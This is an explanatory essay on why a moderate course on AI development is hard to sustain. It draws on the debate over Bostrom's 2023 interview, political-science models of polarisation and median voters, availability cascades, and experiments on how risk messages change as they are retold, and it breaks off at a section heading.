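# Why a moderate course on AI development is hard to hold: polarised debate, simple messages and the example of nuclear power

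## What is a moderate course on AI, and why is it said to be hard to hold?

A moderate course on artificial intelligence means developing it under limits that are proportionate to the danger and open to revision. The alternatives, building as fast as possible or banning the technology, are simpler to state. Several writers doubt that a society can hold the moderate course for long. They argue that short, fixed positions fare better in public debate than qualified ones, so countries end up with too little caution or too much. They usually cite nuclear power as an example.

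The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom voiced a version of this worry in a November 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd. He was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and had spent years warning that AI was an existential risk, by which he means a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently trap humanity in a far worse state than it might have reached. Yet he said that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He wanted concern about the dangers to rise slightly and stop at "the optimal level of concern", but feared that it would keep rising. He said that people move in herds, and that a "stampede" to say negative things about AI might stigmatise the subject until nobody dared defend it, resulting in something close to a permanent ban. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year before.

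Bostrom feared overshoot, which is caution that goes past the useful level and blocks a technology whose benefits would justify its risks. Anyone who calls a restriction an overshoot has already decided how the benefits and risks compare, and people disagree about how they compare for AI.

Bostrom based his own verdict partly on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose humanity must eventually get through advanced synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three in turn. If AI comes first and goes well, Bostrom expected it to deal with the risks from the other two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving biology, a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology, and the same chance of surviving AI in either order.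 The overall chance of survival with AI last is then 0.81 times the chance with AI first.

Bostrom added the complication himself: humanity needs time to prepare for AI, so *a* is not the same number in both orders. On the illustrative figures, waiting still wins if it raises the chance of surviving AI from 70% to anything above about 86%. The argument gives a reason not to wait forever, and says little about whether to wait ten years. (In a later paper on timing, as Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises it, he favoured moving quickly to the capability in many scenarios and then pausing briefly before deployment.)

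### How people heard the interview

UnHerd published the interview as a video, *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), and as an edited text. The title comes from a part of the conversation about surveillance, but most of the quarrel was over other lines that appear only in the video. In one passage, Bostrom says that public alarm is "like a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control finely. In another, the interviewer, Florence Read, asks whether he regrets his focus on risk. He begins with "Yeah", then explains that for decades some 10,000 people had been building AI while perhaps five thought about how to control it. That neglect had now ended, he says, so there was less need to add to the "concern bucket". *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the transcript at length, including both passages, and collects the reactions.

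Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can with few or no special rules, took the remark to mean that Bostrom had renounced his earlier views. Jordan Chase-Young posted the transcript and announced that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". Louis Anslow wrote that Bostrom had broken ranks. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the news with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", a name the investor Peter Thiel had called him more than once. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented the interview as a reversal. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was the exception, responding only with "FFS", which Mowshowitz praised for its honesty.

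Mowshowitz thought Chase-Young's summary was highly misleading, though not quite a lie. Roughly the first 80% of the conversation had consisted of warnings about AI, and Bostrom had said plainly that people were still not worried enough. The episode is an imperfect example of a qualified view being reported as a defection, because Chase-Young posted the long extract beneath the headline and The Daily Beast told its readers that Bostrom still thought concern was too low. Anyone who read past the headline could have seen the qualification, but nobody counted how many people did.

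The worried side's reply was more qualified than the accelerationists' caricature suggests. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He accepted that overreaction was a real risk but wrote that underreaction was "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He expected some overreaction in any realistic future where people survive, because societies rarely get such things exactly right. MIRI's leadership also thinks it would be a catastrophe if humanity never built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

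So the two men agreed on the destination and on the existence of both errors. Mowshowitz, who mostly sided with Bensinger, traced their disagreement to a few cruxes:

- How hard is AI to stop? If it is very hard, even adequate precautions will take far more alarm than exists, and overshoot is a distant problem. Bostrom seemed to think a modest increase would do.
- How likely is disaster if AGI comes soon? Bensinger put this very high.
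- Does rejection last? Bostrom thinks in terms of lock-in, where a society's fear hardens into an orthodoxy that it never revisits. Mowshowitz doubted that cultures stay stuck like that.
- How dangerous is the wait? Bostrom worried about biotechnology and nanotechnology. Mowshowitz expected to worry more about nuclear war than about either for decades, unless AI itself made them more dangerous, as he thought current systems were already doing.

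The third question matters most. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe, while a ban lifted after forty years would be a serious mistake. Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1% and 10%, assuming AGI is not too difficult technically and civilisation lasts at least a few more decades.

People also disagree about how bad a world without AGI would be. The research group AI Impacts collected some bleak predictions, including the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate of a better than even chance that, without AI, humanity ends up within a century "dead or careening towards Venezuela". AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that such a world would more likely muddle along. If that view is right, overshoot would do less harm than Bostrom feared, and a society can accept a greater risk of it.

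### Is there a middle to hold?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to the terms of the exchange. He wrote that society has no single dial marked "reaction" to turn up or down. He expected it to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that help little while neglecting simple ones that would help a lot. Mowshowitz similarly feared that regulation would take away the everyday usefulness of AI while the most advanced systems went ahead at full speed.

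If they are right, a middling amount of alarm does not produce a moderate policy. A government could be strict about chatbots and careless about the most powerful models, and its policy would look moderate on average. Mowshowitz argued roughly that the better a society is at choosing well-aimed measures, the less concern it needs to be safe. A society that chooses poorly needs more fear to get the same protection, and loses more benefits as a result.

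Mowshowitz was not sure that a middle path existed. He noted that in 2023 nobody knew how to stop AI even bluntly, let alone how to restrain the dangerous part for years without turning the public against the rest. He wanted nuance and meant to keep arguing for it. But if the only real options were to build at nearly full speed or never to build a machine with a human-like mind, he would choose never. The moderate course can therefore lose the supporters it needs, even without slogans or tribal feeling, if enough people who prefer it conclude that it is unavailable and back whichever extreme seems less bad.

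### Who holds which position in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved from specialist blogs to the general press. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that everyone might die in the immediate future if progress did not slow. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, described the small panic that followed and the calls from industry leaders for a slowdown. News organisations began printing guides to the camps. One by the news agency AFP, which appeared as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), divided the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. A finer division, with one holder for each position, looks like this:

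- Accelerate. Andreessen opposes regulation of AI and, with his allies, pays for political committees that support candidates from both American parties who promote the industry's growth.
- Light rules. President Trump began his second term by removing barriers to AI development. By March 2026 he had accepted some regulation on the points that troubled voters most, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account. AFP was still describing his White House as "no-holds-barred" in September, so the line between this position and the first is thin.
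- Paced development with outside testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out such a scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and opposes a general pause.
- Pause, meaning a halt that ends at a date or when some condition is met. The physicist Max Tegmark organised the open letter of 2023 that asked for six months. Others name a condition: Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, opened with a photograph of marchers in London who wanted development to stop until safety laws were in place.
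- Ban, meaning a prohibition with no planned end. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.
- Present harms first. The science writer Philip Ball dismisses the talk of apocalypse as a distraction from the problems AI already causes: see Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

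The first five run roughly from less restriction to more, but even their order can mislead. Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence, a much narrower measure than the ban on AI that Bostrom feared. Someone could support that prohibition and fairly relaxed rules for every weaker system, and might reasonably call that combination moderate.

Ball does not fit on the line. He thinks the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public, and he argues this again in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The computer scientist Michael I. Jordan holds a similar view. In an interview (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term that is harmful once it dominates the conversation. The accelerationists accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. LaBossiere suspects something similar of the companies'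 own calls for a slowdown, as do critics who agree on little else.

Describing the AI debate as two poles with a middle between them was a simplification from the start. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023) identified "at least three extremes": people trying to ward off doomsday, Andreessen, who wanted AI built fast and aggressively, and Meredith Whittaker, an industry critic with a firmly negative view of the technology. A few months later, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also separated people worried about the far future from people alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos of the time.

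The labels are also odd because AFP grouped Amodei with doomers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Yet Amodei runs a leading AI company and proposes limits under which it would keep building, which is close to the definition of a moderate course. AFP placed Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the cautious middle because, as large corporations, they were anxious not to be on the wrong side of a political fight. One agency's guide proves little, but a reader who relied on it would not find a moderate policy in the middle group, even though that group's tone is moderate.

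### The argument in three claims

The case that a moderate course is hard to hold breaks into three claims:

1. Simple positions spread better than qualified ones.
2. Politics then hardens around the simple positions.
3. Nuclear power shows the result.

The first claim is about memetic fitness, which is how well an idea survives and spreads as people repeat it, whether or not it is true. People can easily repeat "build it" or "ban it" in full, but they tend to drop the second half of "slightly more concern than now, and then stop". Bensinger made a related complaint in 2023, writing that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were holdovers from a more precise culture that did not rely on zingers, slogans and memes. To make a moderate course hard to hold, though, simple messages must also last and change minds, and everyone may repeat a slogan for a month without changing their opinion.

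The second claim conflates two kinds of polarisation that researchers distinguish. Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question split into two opposed clusters, while affective polarisation means that the camps come to dislike each other more. Either can occur without the other, so people who dislike each other may still want much the same law.

Examples of dislike include Thiel's "Antichrist" and the accelerationists' habit of calling their opponents a cult. Another involves the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous and had found the idea of a public debate too confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Scott Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels.

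The evidence that opinions are moving apart is less clear. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that safety, once a goal shared by the whole industry, had become an ideological battleground, but also that everyone still claimed to support it while meaning different things by the word. The camps also don't divide neatly by party. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. These examples involve people who argue about AI professionally or nearly so, and surveys are needed to tell whether the wider public has split.

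The first two claims come from Bostrom, who spoke of herds, stigma and lock-in. He did not mention nuclear power in the interview. The Daily Beast added that example, arguing that half a century of opposition had catastrophically cut the world's supply of carbon-free energy. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* used the narrower case of Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The moratorium became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The third claim holds only if opposition was what held nuclear power back, the caution exceeded what the danger warranted, and the hardening of opinion caused the excess.

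The argument depends on the history of nuclear power more than it first appears to, because that history is the main reason given for expecting too much caution rather than too little. The first two claims allow for either error. A debate that hardens around simple positions could just as well end with the builders winning and too few precautions, which Bensinger thought far more likely.

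## Why would politics reward fixed positions?

Bostrom said that people move in herds, but he did not explain why a herd should move to one extreme instead of the middle. Other writers have suggested that the public may hear only "more" or "less", that campaigners may exaggerate to shift the compromise, and that doubters may fall silent while people with strong views do most of the talking. These explanations differ on what happens to the middle, and an older theory of elections predicts that competition for votes pulls politicians towards it.

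### One dial

Earlier in 2023 Mowshowitz had tried to work out why Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considered excellent thinkers, were making arguments about AI risk that he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they thought public debate could not handle nuance. In his picture, a single "Dial of Progress" sets how tightly a society restricts everything people do, from building houses to generating power to training AI. The reasoning then runs as follows:

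1. People hear every proposal as a call to turn the dial up or down.
2. The best policy would be progress nearly everywhere, with a narrow exception for AI that might kill everyone.
3. The public does not hear an exception. It hears "less".
4. Arguing for the exception therefore slows housing and energy too. Within AI, it produces rules that favour established firms and spoil useful products without stopping dangerous ones.
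5. Anyone who wants progress should attack the exception in public, even if they would privately like to have it.

Mowshowitz thought this model incomplete but partly true. He was guessing at motives, though in Cowen's case he had a precedent from the pandemic.

In the spring of 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed variolation against Covid-19. Healthy volunteers would take a tiny dose of the virus and stay isolated in "Hero Hotels" until they recovered. Hanson expected the low dose to cut deaths by a factor of 3 to 30. Cowen's blog post *Why I do not favor variolation for Covid-19* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) lists eight objections, most of them practical, such as the shortage of medical staff. The fifth is that a society can absorb only a few "very blunt messages" from its leaders, so a president cannot tell everyone to hide and also announce that the young will be exposed. On Twitter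 on 31 March, Hanson had protested that he only wanted governments to *allow* small groups to try it. He asked whether even that would end with the virus running wild, and Cowen said yes.

Hanson answered in *Reply to Cowen On Variolation*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. If people could do only what leaders had the time and nerve to endorse, he wrote, they could do very little. His answer points to a gap in the third step above. The whole public needs to understand an exception only if everyone has to act on it. A rule about training the largest AI models would bind a few companies, and most people could ignore the details.

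The pandemic offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. Mowshowitz thought the main fight really was over a single scale, from "do more" to "return to normal". But he also noted that policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings became more sensible over time because some people kept asking for the sensible version of each measure.

A commenter on his essay went further and argued that elites create the single dial by assuming that it exists. Officials first said that masks did not work, when they could have said that masks were scarce and hospital staff needed them first. They later said that masks did work, without explaining that the evidence was favourable but incomplete. On this account, officials never gave the public a nuanced message, so nobody learned whether people could follow one. Either explanation would produce a debate full of blunt messages, so telling them apart takes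 experiments on what people retain from a qualified message.

Hanson described something like the dial in 2007 but explained it differently. In Overcoming Bias' *Policy Tug-O-War*, he imagined a space of possible policies with thousands of dimensions, of which public debate covers only a few. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson attributed this to the way people form coalitions. In his account, readers place any proposal along a few familiar dimensions to find out whose side the writer is on, and if they cannot tell, they suspect the writer of being on the other side. That would put a writer who takes a qualified position at a disadvantage even among readers who understand it perfectly.

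Hanson advised people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways. For instance, they could keep total taxes fixed and argue about what to tax, instead of whether taxes should be higher. He thought few people would bother to resist such proposals, though few would support them either. So the dial theory predicts that a narrow exception for dangerous AI will come under attack, while Hanson's account predicts mostly indifference.

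Hanson's own experience with variolation fits the picture of a single dial better, since Cowen immediately treated his unusual proposal as a call for a weaker lockdown. But Bannon and Warren could hardly have ended up on the same side of an AI bill if opinion on AI already followed the main divide in Congress.

### Pulling on the rope

Packy McCormick used the same image to reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Narrative Tug-of-War*, published in his technology newsletter, Not Boring, in late November 2023. The knot in the rope stands for the range of policies that a society finds acceptable. Each side pulls towards its extreme to move the knot, without expecting to get everything it asks for. McCormick compared this to a company that lists a $7,000 plan to make its $69 plan look reasonable. Yudkowsky had called for governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Andreessen's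 manifesto had listed "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. McCormick thought both positions sounded absurd in isolation but made sense as pulls on the rope.

As a toy example of the incentive, suppose policy always lands halfway between the positions two camps announce, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 100 (no rules). One camp really wants 30 and the other wants 70.

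| First camp announces | Second camp announces | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (honest) | 70 (honest) | 50 |
| 0 | 70 (honest) | 35 |
| 30 (honest) | 100 | 65 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

Each camp does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate, policy ends up exactly where it would have if both had been honest, but nobody in the debate is saying what they want. Someone who heard only the speeches would conclude that nobody held a moderate position any more.

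McCormick cited "d/acc" as a middle position that gained from the contest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed it because he wanted people to keep building but to favour technologies that protect people. McCormick argued that there might have been no room for this idea without the extremes on either side. Only the record of actual movements can show whether uncompromising allies help moderates.

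McCormick also argues, more pessimistically, that the contest is lopsided. Those who want restrictions have to win only once, while those who want growth have to keep up their effort until the technology has proved itself. This is because rules are hard to repeal and tend to get stricter. His example is nuclear energy. McCormick openly sided with the optimists, and their opponents can argue that the builders are the ones who have to win only once if nobody can recall a dangerous system after its release.

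A reader objected below the post that McCormick had left out the question people were arguing about, whether AI will cause human extinction. The answer depends on technical facts, and the midpoint between two campaigns isn't necessarily right. In the toy calculation, if the danger warranted a policy of 20 or 80, an evenly balanced contest would still produce 50.

### How doubters fall silent

Bostrom's fear of a stampede is closest to a theory by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems truer the more often people repeat it, while doubters go quiet.

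Part of the process is that people treat other people's beliefs as information. In one illustration, Ames says that an old waste dump is dangerous. Barr has reservations but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but believes it because two others do. Douglas sees three alarmed people and accepts the claim without further thought, and Entin assumes that so many friends cannot all be wrong. All five now agree, although only Ames could have contributed any evidence.

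The other part is about reputation. Some people go along with a claim they doubt because they want approval or fear blame. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still overstate the danger, in case the public later decides it was serious and calls her weak on the environment. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that when almost everyone seems to favour emergency action, the few who advise against it must justify themselves at length, while the majority need not explain anything. This should be especially hard on people with qualified views, which take longest to explain.

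When people hide these doubts, everyone else hears less dissent. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where buried chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. At first she thinks the press is overreacting, and she finds neighbours who agree. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer of them and reads fewer sceptical articles, until she wonders whether she has missed something obvious. When she finally joins in, the remaining sceptics lose another ally. Kuran and Sunstein called the loss of dissent that accompanies growing alarm an "unavailability cascade", and it may eventually stop the doubts from occurring to people at all.

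The theory favours neither camp in the AI debate, although one camp has adopted it. In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen called it the most important idea he had come across in twenty years, and opened with a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. But Kuran and Sunstein wrote that a cascade can also dampen concern about a serious danger, and that many people can die as a result. They also thought campaigners often do good by setting off a cascade about a problem the public has neglected.

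It also does not settle how long rejection lasts, the most important point of disagreement between Bostrom and Mowshowitz. A consensus that rests on little information can shift after a small shock. Yet Kuran and Sunstein also warned that mass delusions may last indefinitely, particularly once people have stopped voicing doubts. The number of people who privately disagree therefore matters, but public debate is a poor guide to it.

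Cascades also have limits. They can spread through one group and not another, so a country may have two running in opposite directions, which would produce issue polarisation. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, used cascades to help explain why nations fear different risks. People also do not give up things whose benefits they can plainly see. Reports about the dangers of X-rays and driving, for example, have changed behaviour very little. A cascade against a technology that people use every day should therefore be harder to start than one against a technology they know only from the news.

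The main weakness of Kuran and Sunstein's argument is its evidence. They relied on three scares, chosen because they thought the response had been harmful: Love Canal, the apple chemical Alar, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. These cases show how a cascade can work, but not how often alarm escalates and how often it fades.

### Loud minorities and the voter in the middle

Moderates can be underrepresented in a debate even if nobody mishears, exaggerates or hides a doubt. For example, a group of 100 people might have 60 moderates and 20 people at each end of the debate. If each moderate speaks up with a probability of 0.1 and each person at the ends with a probability of 0.6, then on average 6 moderates and 24 people from the ends will speak. The ends would make up 80% of the speakers, though they are only 40% of the group.

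These numbers are invented, but they show how much a group's share of the debate depends on its willingness to speak. Moderates would have to speak up four times as often, with a probability of 0.4, to supply half the voices. If hearing so few people like themselves discourages them and they speak half as often as they do now, their share falls from 20% to about 11%. Kuran and Sunstein similarly argued that five people who insist that failing to recycle cans is a horrible crime may exert more pressure than fifty with mild concerns.

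Now the same 100 people vote. In the model that the economist Anthony Downs published in 1957, parties want only to win office and choose policies to get votes. Astral Codex Ten's *Secrets of the Median Voter Theorem* argues that if one party stands in the centre, the other moves far to the right, and everyone votes for the nearer one, the centrist party wins easily. The losing party's best response is to move back towards the centre, so both end up beside the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other.

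In the example, a moderate candidate who faces a candidate from one end gets the votes of the 60 moderates and the 20 people at the opposite end, and wins by 80 votes to 20, even though the extremes supply 80% of the voices in the debate. Loud minorities can therefore make a debate sound extreme, but they affect policy only if the median-voter model fails.

Something usually does. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, listed more than a dozen assumptions behind the model and found that breaking almost any of them tends to push the parties apart. Several look doubtful for AI:

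- *All policies lie on one line.* The AI camps do not fit on one. With several dimensions, parties tend to talk up the issues where voters already trust them instead of meeting in the middle on each issue.
- *Voters know where candidates stand.* If the dial theory is even partly right, voters will hear a candidate with a qualified position as a supporter of "more" or "less".
- *There is one round of voting.* In the United States, candidates usually have to win a party primary first.
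- *People vote for whoever is closest to them on policy.* Someone who favours measured rules on AI may well choose a candidate because of taxes or healthcare.

Grofman showed the effect of separate parties with a small model by the political scientist Anthony McGann. Spread voters evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and divide them into two parties at the point *x*. The median member of the left party stands at *x*/2, and the median member of the right party at (1 + *x*)/2. The voter on the boundary is equally happy with either party when those two points are equally far away:

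*x* − *x*/2 = (1 + *x*)/2 − *x*

The solution is *x* = 1/2, which puts the two party medians at 1/4 and 3/4. If each party nominates someone who matches its median member, each candidate stands halfway between the centre and one end. Grofman called this sort of result "moderate extremism". On AI, one party would be somewhat keener on rules than the other, a much smaller difference than that between banning AI and building it.

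Some distance between parties may even be useful. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani showed that when parties are unsure what voters want, a little divergence leaves every voter better off in expectation. If the two platforms differ slightly, one of them is more likely to be close to the median voter's position than if they are identical.

Downs (1957) argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that elections give some people more influence than others. Most of the analysis assumes that information is costly. Under that assumption, people who can pay to inform undecided voters influence more votes than their own, and a rational government gives them more than proportional weight. It also gives extra attention to people with intense views on an issue, because they are more likely to vote on that issue alone.

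Minorities who care more about AI than moderates do can pull policy off centre when one end of the debate is larger, richer or better organised than the other. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 60 are moderates who vote on other matters and 40 are at the two ends and vote only on AI. If each end has 20 voters, a candidate who courts one gains 20 votes and loses 20. If the ends have 25 and 15, courting the larger one brings a net gain of 10 votes, because the moderates' votes don't depend on AI.

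### Careful reasoners can drift apart too

Several philosophers have studied whether opinions can polarise among people who reason well. They use computer simulations in which agents exchange arguments and revise their beliefs.

The early results depended on handicaps. In a 2019 model by Singer and colleagues, each agent could remember only seven of 500 reasons, and dropped whichever one least supported its current opinion. The agents polarised, but not when they had perfect memory. In a 2018 model by O'Connor and Weatherall, agents polarised when they mistrusted those with different beliefs, but not otherwise.

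In *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, Kopecky (2023) simulated twelve agents debating 15 propositions, and later 20. The agents remembered every argument, kept their beliefs consistent and accepted the conclusion of any argument whose premises they accepted. When a new argument made an agent's position untenable, the agent moved to the nearest defensible one. Kopecky ran the simulation 1,000 times for each style of arguing. Even when they started with random beliefs, the agents formed groups that grew more alike internally and further apart from one another.

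The way agents argued strongly affected how polarised they became. Polarisation was high when agents argued only from premises they accepted themselves, and especially persistent when they did so only to support their own conclusions. That style could even split a population that began with 80% agreement. Polarisation stayed low when agents argued from premises the other side accepted, including when they used those premises to attack the other side's beliefs. In groups that began fully divided, arguing from the other side's premises brought the two sides closer.

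So a polarised debate does not prove that the people in it are irrational. But Kopecky's model covers issue polarisation and not affective polarisation, because its agents never come to dislike one another or stop listening. It has no slogans or voters. It also does not place positions on a single line with a middle, so it cannot show that fixed positions beat moderate ones.

Reluctance to change one's mind may explain more about why positions stay fixed. Handfield, García and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike revising them. Each debater's payoff is

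*u* = *w* × *v* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs held at the end, *d* is the number of changes of mind along the way, and *w* is how much the debater cares about truth. Suppose *w* is 2. A debater who ends up with two true beliefs after three changes of mind scores 1. A debater who refuses to engage and keeps the one true belief they started with scores 2, so refusing pays better.

Two debaters may both gain if both argue in ways that expose errors, but each may prefer to leave that disruptive work to the other. Handfield and colleagues found such dilemmas across a wide range of settings. They also found that making debaters care more about truth could sometimes leave the pair worse off, because it changed which strategies were stable. Their debaters face only the private discomfort of changing their minds. A politician or campaigner who changes position in public also risks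 losing allies, as Hanson's account of loyalty would suggest, and so has a stronger reason not to change.

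## Do simple and alarming messages outlast balanced ones?

Cowen thought a society could absorb only a few blunt messages, but a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay suspected that officials had never tried any other kind. Psychologists can test part of this dispute by giving someone a detailed account of a risk, having it passed from person to person, and recording what the last listener hears.

A message can be short, negative or extreme, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. People who say that simple, alarming messages win tend not to separate them. "Build it" is short and extreme but positive. "Test it first" is short and moderate. A long report predicting that AI will cost some clerks their jobs is negative, but neither short nor extreme. If only shortness helps a message spread, supporters of a moderate course need a better slogan. Their problem is much harder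 if extremity helps, because they can't make their message extreme without giving up the moderate position.

### How much survives a retelling

In a diffusion chain, one person passes a message to a second, who retells it to a third, as in the children's game of Telephone. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method around 1930. He found that British volunteers who retold a Native American story gradually changed it to fit their own culture.

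*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used the method to study talk about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about it, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information across the 15 chains.

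In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen remained after the next step and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People later in the chain added two other claims that also reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

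Statements were lost at a higher rate when Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had people write messages instead of talking. On average, a statement about nuclear energy had a 37% chance of being lost at each retelling, and a statement about food additives had a 35% chance.

If we use the nuclear figure, a statement has a 63% chance of surviving one retelling and about a 25% chance (0.63³) of surviving three. A claim about AI might have three qualifications: companies should keep developing AI, but outsiders should test the largest models, governments should be able to halt a dangerous one, and the rules should expire unless lawmakers renew them. If people drop each of the four parts independently, the whole claim has about a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of surviving three retellings.

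| Chance of losing a statement at each retelling | One statement survives three retellings | A claim and its three qualifications all survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (later steps of the triclosan chains) | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 37% (nuclear energy) | 0.25 | 0.004 |

A radical message with three supporting reasons would lose its parts just as quickly. But "ban it" is still "ban it" without the reasons, whereas the claim about AI becomes "keep developing AI" without its qualifications. If each part has a 37% chance of being lost at each retelling, all three qualifications will have gone in 42% of the cases where the main claim survives three retellings. Forgetting can therefore turn a moderate position into an extreme one, even if nobody in the chain prefers extremes.

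The calculation probably overstates the problem. People may remember a claim and its limit as a single thought, particularly if the speaker puts them in one short phrase. They also hear about important subjects more than once. Someone who hears four separate versions, each after three retellings, has a 68% chance of hearing any given part at least once, and about a 22% chance of hearing all four parts. And a person who reposts an article online passes on every word, although many readers may see only the headline. On the other hand, the calculation counts a distorted statement as having survived, and statements in the nuclear chains had a 43% chance of distortion at each retelling.

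### Does retelling make a message more negative?

In the triclosan chains, positive statements faded faster than negative ones. According to Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones.

The articles that started the chains were far from balanced, however. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) reused them in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* and found that 81% of the statements that took a side were negative. They asked 141 people to read the articles and write a message to someone else. In the control group's messages, about 77% of the statements that took a side were negative, so a single retelling did not increase the negative share. The share of neutral statements fell from 55% in the articles to 44% in the messages.

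The other participants had first gone through a stressful mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test. The articles raised their concern by 11 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 in the control group, and their messages were less negative. So a stressed public is not necessarily easier to alarm, at least when the stress is unrelated to the risk.

Jagiello and Hills started from balanced texts to test whether dread makes messages turn negative faster. A dread risk is a danger that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, such as a reactor accident. The researchers recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person,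 each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person in one branch saw only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the original documents.

Messages became more negative as they moved along the chains. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements that took a side were negative in the nuclear chains, compared with 65% in the food chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded subjects.

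Their statistics do not establish this. The increase along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but that does not show that the two trends differ. The direct test is the interaction between topic and a person's position in the chain, which was far from significant (p = 0.622). With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It does show that people wrote more negatively about nuclear energy overall.

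Even that may be explained without dread. Participants were already more concerned about a new nuclear plant near their home than about additives in their country's food, and people who start out worried tend to write more negative messages. Jagiello and Hills also acknowledged that both subjects had been in the news for decades, so earlier retellings had probably shaped what participants believed. They suggested repeating the experiment with invented risks.

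Calling the texts balanced is also questionable. The nuclear documents contained as many positive statements as negative ones, but the positive ones included a plant's contribution to local taxes, while the negative ones included cancer risks for children near Fukushima. Someone who remembers the cancer risks and forgets the taxes may be judging the risks to be more important.

The sixth person in a chain distorted 20% of statements after seeing the original documents, compared with 61% in the branch where people saw only the previous retelling, and added more new material. But in the nuclear chains, the messages written after seeing the documents were still more negative than those at the start, and did not differ significantly in negativity from those in the other branch. People can apparently report facts accurately and still choose mostly negative ones. Publishing a balanced message again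 may therefore not restore its balance, although the comparison rests on seven people in each branch.

Participants who said they knew more about the subject changed their opinion of the risk less after reading a negative message. The messages they wrote were also less negative, though in the nuclear chains alone this effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

### Tellers pull the message towards their own view

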